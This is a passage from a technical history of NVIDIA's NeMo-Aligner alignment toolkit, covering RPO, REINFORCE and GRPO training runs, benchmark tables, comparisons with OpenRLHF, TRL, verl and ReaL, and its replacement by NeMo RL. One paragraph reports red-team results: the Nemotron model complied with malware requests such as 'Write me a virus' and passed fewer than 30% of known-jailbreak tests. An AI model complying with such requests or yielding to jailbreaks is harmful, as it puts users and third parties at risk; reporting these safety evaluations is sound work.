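In the earlier DPO example, the margin had reached 0.5. If the reward gap is also 0.5, the RPO loss is zero and training doesn't change the margin, whereas DPO keeps widening it with a weight of 0.38. If the reward gap is 2, RPO also widens the margin, with a weight of 0.26. If the gap is 0.1, RPO narrows the margin, with a weight of 0.10. As the gap grows without limit, $\sigma(g)$ approaches 1 and the formula becomes the DPO loss, so using DPO is in effect equivalent to treating every chosen response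 as infinitely better than the rejected one.

NVIDIA tested the model after every stage:

| Benchmark | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| IFEval (obeying exact instructions) | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
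| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |

The MT-Bench scores come from a version with corrected reference answers, where scores run about 0.8 lower than on the original. The changes between RPO rounds and the slight drop after DPO are small enough to be noise. General SFT brought the largest gains on most tests. RPO's clearest gain is on IFEval, where the share of prompts the model followed in full rose from 61.7% to 78.2% in one round.

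RPO started from the DPO model and used 300,000 pairs instead of 160,000, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods. NVIDIA also built some training prompts from IFEval's instruction templates, such as a request for three paragraphs, so part of the improvement may come from practice at the kind of task in the test.

Human judges found the finished Nemotron model about as good as the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Across 136 prompts, they preferred Nemotron's answer in 28% of comparisons and GPT-4's in 25%, and rated the two equal in the rest.

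The safety results were mixed. On AEGIS, NVIDIA's collection of risky prompts, a classifier judged few of the model's answers unsafe, and the overall result was comparable to Llama 3 70B Instruct's. NVIDIA found more problems with Garak, a program that tests for known weaknesses. The model complied with some requests for malware, including "Write me a virus", and denied that certain prime numbers were prime. It passed fewer than 30% of the tests with known jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. NVIDIA noted that training a model to be helpful tends to make it easier to exploit. The company's stage-by-stage scores don't cover safety, so they don't show whether DPO and RPO made this weakness better or worse.

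### Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B and REINFORCE

NVIDIA probably also used the toolkit to train its next prominent model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, released in October 2024, but the evidence is indirect. The model card for a converted copy, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct-HF*, gives benchmark results for the original model "as evaluated in NeMo-Aligner". The card for the matching reward model, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, includes instructions for running that model with the toolkit.

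The company trained this model with REINFORCE, which needs no critic. The actor generates four responses to each prompt, and training compares each response's reward with the average of the other three. Wang and colleagues compared REINFORCE with PPO, using the same starting model, reward model and prompts. The Arena Hard score rose from 55.7 to 85.0 with REINFORCE and to 58.6 with PPO, although they tried more settings for PPO. This comparison is much better evidence about the algorithms than scores from unrelated models.

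The size of the gain is less certain, because Arena Hard uses a GPT-4 model as judge and the REINFORCE model's answers were longer. The REINFORCE model ranked first on Arena Hard at the start of October. Later that month, it ranked ninth on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, and 26th after an adjustment for style.

### Llama-Nemotron Ultra: reinforcement learning on 576 GPUs

NVIDIA's largest documented training run with the toolkit produced Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), the company made a smaller, faster version of Llama 3.1 405B by removing or shrinking parts of individual layers. It then trained this version by SFT on answers from other models, including long chains of reasoning from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. SFT brought Ultra close to DeepSeek-R1 on several tests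 but not past it, so NVIDIA turned to reinforcement learning.

The algorithm was GRPO, which NVIDIA added in a development branch of NeMo-Aligner. For each of 72 prompts per step, the actor wrote 16 responses, and a separate Llama 3.3 70B model checked whether each final answer was correct. A second reward checked that the model put its reasoning between the right markers. GRPO then measures how good each response is relative to the others for the same prompt. With $r_i$ for the reward of response $i$, this relative score, called the advantage, is

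$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The correct answers then have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, which is one reason to avoid easy questions. NVIDIA had a smaller model attempt each question eight times, discarded those it answered correctly at least 75% of the time, and ordered the rest roughly from easy to hard.

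GRPO has no critic, so NVIDIA no longer needed the two-group layout it had used for PPO. It ran training and generation in turns on the same GPUs, and replaced TensorRT-LLM with vLLM, which stores the KV cache in small blocks to waste less memory. Training still used Megatron-LM, but the run lacked two of the main parts of the PPO system, so it is weak evidence for that system's design.

The run used 72 nodes, or 576 H100s, and took about 140,000 GPU-hours, or about ten days. During training, the GPUs held four copies of the model's weights, each spread over 144 GPUs in 18 pipeline stages. During generation, they held 72 copies, one per node. At the start of each step, the software gathered the new weights from the pipeline stages, converted them to vLLM's format and wrote them to shared memory. It then cleared the training data off the GPUs, loaded the weights into vLLM, generated the responses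 and swapped the training data back in.

Memory was the main difficulty. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 506 gigabytes, which, spread across a node, fills 63 of the 80 gigabytes on each GPU. That left little room for the KV cache and any data the training program still kept there. Because the layers differed in size, gathering the weights also created some very large blocks of data, including one of 26 gigabytes. NVIDIA moved part of the conversion to the CPUs, whose memory could also run out. It also had to turn off CUDA graphs, which reduce delays by launching many GPU kernels with a single command.

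Generation took up most of each step, and NVIDIA sped it up with FP8, a format that uses one byte per number instead of two. vLLM converted the weights to FP8 as it loaded them, while training continued at higher precision. This made generation 1.4 times as fast and freed enough memory to turn CUDA graphs back on, which brought the total speedup to 1.8 times. The responses then came from a copy of the actor with slightly rounded weights, but the actor still improved during training.

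On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model scored 66.4% after SFT and 76.0% in its final form, compared with 71.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Most of the gain probably came from the GRPO run, though two short rounds of reinforcement learning followed. The 4.5-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 is less certain than the gain, because it amounts to only about nine of the test's 198 questions. NVIDIA also used some of its reasoning benchmarks to choose among versions of the model.

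Users can switch the long reasoning off, but in that mode the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 46.7% after SFT to 20.0%.

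## Comparison with OpenRLHF and TRL, and replacement by NeMo RL

For the Ultra run, NVIDIA had already replaced TensorRT-LLM with vLLM and dropped the two-group layout. Other open-source libraries had made different choices from the start. Two of the main alternatives were TRL, from Hugging Face, and OpenRLHF, whose developers included engineers from ByteDance, Tencent, NetEase and Alibaba. The table shows how the three libraries ran PPO in 2024.

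| | TRL | OpenRLHF | NeMo-Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model format | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | NeMo, after conversion |
| How training splits the model | ZeRO | ZeRO | tensor and pipeline parallelism |
| Separate engine for generation | none | vLLM | TensorRT-LLM, from May 2024 |
| GPUs for the four models | shared by all | separate for each model, or shared by pairs | two groups |

Most developers publish open models in Hugging Face's format, so TRL and OpenRLHF could load them directly. A NeMo-Aligner user had to convert the model before training, and convert the result back to use it with Hugging Face's software.

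### The argument over Megatron

In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) considered Megatron's tensor and pipeline parallelism for large models but decided against it because, they wrote, Megatron was incompatible with Hugging Face's library and each new kind of model required extensive changes to the source code. NVIDIA's *Changelog* for the NeMo framework supports the second point, since the company added model families a few at a time, with Falcon, Mixtral, Mistral and Code Llama in one release and Gemma in the next.

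OpenRLHF combined three existing tools instead. Ray, a system for running programs across many machines, assigned the models to GPUs and coordinated their work. vLLM generated the responses, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed library trained the models with a method called ZeRO. In its fullest form, ZeRO has each GPU store only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimiser averages. Before computing a layer, the GPU fetches the rest of that layer's weights from the other GPUs, and discards them afterwards. Each GPU therefore runs the whole model on its own examples, and the software doesn't need special code to divide the arithmetic inside each layer.

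ZeRO requires more communication between GPUs than pipeline parallelism does. For a 70-billion-parameter model, ZeRO has each GPU fetch nearly 140 gigabytes of weights in every pass. A pipeline stage sends the next stage only its intermediate results, which are about 34 megabytes for a 2,048-token example (2,048 tokens × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes). ZeRO on its own also needs at least one example per GPU. In NVIDIA's largest scaling test, the actor trained on 512 GPUs with 128 examples per update, so ZeRO alone would have left three quarters of the GPUs idle.

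NVIDIA later ran into a similar limit with NeMo RL. The first version trained models only with PyTorch's built-in tools, which can split weights much as ZeRO does. As models approached hundreds of billions of parameters, NVIDIA found that training steps became "infeasibly slow", partly because intermediate results took up so much memory that the GPUs had to recompute them instead of storing them. The same reasoning counts against using TRL for models of that size, although NVIDIA's finding didn't come from testing TRL.

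Some outside evidence also supports pipeline parallelism. *REAL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competing system that searches automatically for a fast way to split each task. For training a 70-billion-parameter actor on 128 GPUs, the search chose 16 pipeline stages and two-way tensor parallelism. Training the actor took 108.0 seconds per step, compared with 163.4 seconds for a conventional split with four pipeline stages and eight-way tensor parallelism. This comparison doesn't include ZeRO, so it shows the value of a long pipeline only among Megatron-style splits.

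Hu and colleagues criticized how TRL saved memory in PPO. It merged the actor and the critic into one model or relied on LoRA, and they argued that both could make the trained model worse. The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model, which isn't possible when it is merged with the actor. According to their feature comparison, TRL couldn't run PPO with full training on a 70-billion-parameter model and had no separate generation engine, though Hugging Face has since added vLLM to some of TRL's reinforcement-learning methods.

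OpenRLHF's layout left many GPUs idle. In a test with 70-billion-parameter models on 32 GPUs, vLLM had 16 GPUs and each of the four PPO models had four. A batch of 1,024 prompts took 4,489 seconds, including 1,801 seconds of training, when only the actor's and critic's eight GPUs were in use. OpenRLHF was still 2.3 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's RLHF system, which Hu and colleagues had tuned for the comparison.

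These figures can't be compared fairly with NVIDIA's. The OpenRLHF test used about 40 GPU-hours for 1,024 responses, and NeMo-Aligner used about 10 with Llama 3 70B on 96 GPUs. But NVIDIA used H100s, which have roughly three times the peak arithmetic speed of the A800s in the OpenRLHF test, and the responses may have differed in length.

### Two benchmarks from competitors

Two groups ran such tests, and both were presenting a faster system of their own. Sheng and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, built HybridFlow, whose code is public as verl. Mei and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, built ReaL.

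| | HybridFlow benchmark | ReaL benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | 128 A100s | 128 H100s |
| Actor sizes | 7 to 70 billion parameters | 7 to 70 billion parameters |
| Responses per step | 1,024 | 512 to 4,096, rising with the cluster |
| NeMo-Aligner version | 0.2.0 | 0.4.0, with TensorRT-LLM |
| OpenRLHF version | 0.2.5 | 0.4.2 |
| New system's lead over NeMo-Aligner | 12.52 times on average, 20.57 at most | 3.58 times at most |
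| New system's lead over OpenRLHF | 3.25 times on average, 5.93 at most | 3.58 times at most |

In the HybridFlow comparison, the ratio of the two averages suggests that OpenRLHF was nearly four times as fast as NeMo-Aligner, though this is only a rough guide. Sheng and colleagues blamed NeMo-Aligner's slow generation, which did not use a KV cache. According to the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of nemo-aligner*, a page in an index of open-source software, version 0.2.0 came before TensorRT-LLM support, which reached a regular release only in version 0.4.0. The HybridFlow paper appeared in September 2024, the same month as version 0.4.0, so its figure for NeMo-Aligner was out of date almost immediately.

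Slow generation can't fully explain the gap, however. Generation took at most 81.2% of NeMo-Aligner's step, so scoring and training took at least 18.8%. Since NeMo-Aligner's step took 12.52 times as long as HybridFlow's on average, scoring and training alone took about 2.35 times as long as an entire HybridFlow step (0.188 × 12.52). Version 0.2.0 would therefore have been slower than HybridFlow even with instant generation.

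The two-group layout is unlikely to be the cause, since Sheng and colleagues found it the fastest on some larger clusters. They also tried a 13-billion-parameter actor with a 70-billion-parameter critic and reward model. With up to 64 GPUs, having all the models share every GPU was 44.8% faster on average than the alternatives, but the two-group layout was fastest with 96. With 128, the best arrangement gave the critic half the GPUs and moved the reward model to the GPUs used by the actor and the reference policy. This shortened the wait for scores because the small actor finished its own work early.

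Configuration may explain part of the remaining gap. The speed of a Megatron-based system depends heavily on how the user sets the parallelism sizes and the number of examples each GPU processes at once. HybridFlow and OpenRLHF also share an author, Xibin Wu, so Sheng and colleagues probably knew OpenRLHF better than NeMo-Aligner.

The ReaL benchmark is the better guide to the finished toolkit's speed because it used a version with TensorRT-LLM. Mei and colleagues charted each system's speed, but the only figure they state for the comparison is ReaL's maximum speedup of 3.58 times across all four rivals, which also included DeepSpeed-Chat and verl. ReaL was therefore at most 3.58 times as fast as NeMo-Aligner in any setting where both ran. Since ReaL also outperformed verl, verl should have been no more than 3.58 times as fast as NeMo-Aligner in those settings, compared with an average of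 12.52 times in the earlier test.

The two tests differ in hardware and settings, and verl used PyTorch's tools for training in the ReaL benchmark, so TensorRT-LLM may not be the only reason the gap is smaller. Still, the change is consistent with NVIDIA's own finding that a step took 6.93 times as long without TensorRT-LLM. The ReaL figures don't show whether NeMo-Aligner or OpenRLHF was faster.

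Both groups made every response the same length. This keeps the comparison simple, but real responses vary in length, and vLLM gains speed by starting a new response as soon as another finishes. Equal lengths also left NeMo-Aligner's worker pool with no uneven work to balance. They particularly suited ReaL, which plans the whole step in advance and, as its developers acknowledged, depends on predictable workloads.

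None of these papers includes timings for TRL. Sheng and colleagues left out several other frameworks because DeepSpeed-Chat's developers had reported that they were slower, and Hu and colleagues compared TRL only on features. There is good reason to think TRL was less suited to PPO on very large models in 2024, but there is no measurement of how much slower it was than NeMo-Aligner.

### How development ended

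NVIDIA's package releases span only 15 months.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.0 | 4 December 2023 | SFT, reward models, PPO, DPO and SteerLM |
| 0.2.0 | 13 March 2024 | SPIN; LoRA for SFT and SteerLM |
| 0.3.0 (beta) | May 2024 | TensorRT-LLM for PPO |
| 0.3.1 | 3 June 2024 | LoRA for PPO and DPO |
| 0.4.0 | 23 September 2024 | RPO; TensorRT-LLM in a regular release |
| 0.5.0 | 14 November 2024 | KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad |
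| 0.6.0 | 7 January 2025 | REINFORCE; training a small model to imitate a larger one |
| 0.7.0 | 12 March 2025 | better support for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token |

The last release also fixed a bug, introduced in 0.6.0, that affected how well models trained when using Megatron's distributed optimiser, which spreads the optimiser's data across the GPUs. Results from 0.6.0 with that setting may therefore be unreliable. The release notes don't list GRPO, the algorithm NVIDIA used for Llama-Nemotron Ultra.

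Ecosyste.ms dates the creation of NeMo RL's repository to 16 March 2025, four days after the release of NeMo-Aligner 0.7.0. NVIDIA then dropped NeMo-Aligner from its April 2025 software package and told anyone who still wanted it to stay on the February package or an earlier one. On 15 May, NVIDIA announced at the top of the NeMo-Aligner project page that it no longer actively maintained the code, and recommended NeMo RL for its Hugging Face integration, Megatron optimisations and use of Ray. OpenRLHF already had Hugging Face integration and used Ray a year earlier. NVIDIA made the NeMo-Aligner repository read-only on 19 November 2025.

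NVIDIA was also breaking up the wider NeMo framework at the time. It said the framework had grown so large that users struggled to find what they needed, and that its standard training loop, from the PyTorch Lightning library, was hard to customise. NeMo-Aligner depended on that framework, so NVIDIA would have had to rebuild much of NeMo-Aligner anyway to keep it going.

### What NeMo RL changed

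NeMo RL adopted several of the design choices that had distinguished OpenRLHF. It uses Ray to manage the GPUs and, in its standard set-up, loads Hugging Face models directly and generates responses with vLLM. NVIDIA later added two more generation engines, SGLang and one built into Megatron. The Megatron engine avoids converting the weights between training and generation. NeMo RL's generation engines do not include TensorRT-LLM, which gave NeMo-Aligner its largest speed gain.

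Megatron, which NeMo-Aligner required, is optional in NeMo RL. NVIDIA added it in July 2025, and users choose between it and PyTorch's tools in a settings file, so only some users still need to convert between formats. By August 2026, NVIDIA's guidance was that jobs on up to 1,000 GPUs needed no conversion, while larger ones should use Megatron and convert. Among NeMo-Aligner's largest documented runs, only the Llama 3.1 405B test, on 1,008 GPUs, would have needed conversion under that rule. Model size is also a consideration, since it was the subject of NVIDIA's complaint about the PyTorch tools.

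NeMo RL also works at a much smaller scale. Its introductory example trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a single GPU. It also supports multi-turn training with tool use. NeMo RL can generate new responses while training on earlier ones, whereas NeMo-Aligner's PPO began training only after a whole batch of responses was complete.

NeMo RL kept SFT, reward-model training and DPO from NeMo-Aligner. Its DPO settings include a small SFT loss on the chosen responses, which NVIDIA had also used for Nemotron-4 340B. GRPO, which had been on a development branch of NeMo-Aligner, became central to NeMo RL.

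PPO took much longer to return. NVIDIA's *Algorithms*, the list of training methods for NeMo RL 0.6.0 (released on 30 April 2026), does not include it, but the list for version 0.7.0 does. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* describes the usual actor-critic setup. NVIDIA therefore had no listed replacement for PPO, the main algorithm in NeMo-Aligner's RLHF, for nearly a year after telling users to switch.

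Neither list includes SteerLM, SPIN, RPO or KTO. The newer entries are mostly GRPO variants, such as DAPO, and distillation methods, in which a small model generates responses and learns from a larger model's probabilities for each token. A developer who needs SteerLM or SPIN would have to use the archived toolkit or reimplement the method.

NVIDIA reports using NeMo RL to post-train its own Nemotron 3 Nano, announced in December 2025, and Nemotron 3 Super, announced in March 2026, and has published instructions for reproducing both. The *Release Notes* for NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's collection of training environments, describe the tasks and data for the later Nemotron 3 Ultra but don't name the training library. The same release made those environments available to users of verl, the system that had outpaced NeMo-Aligner in 2024.
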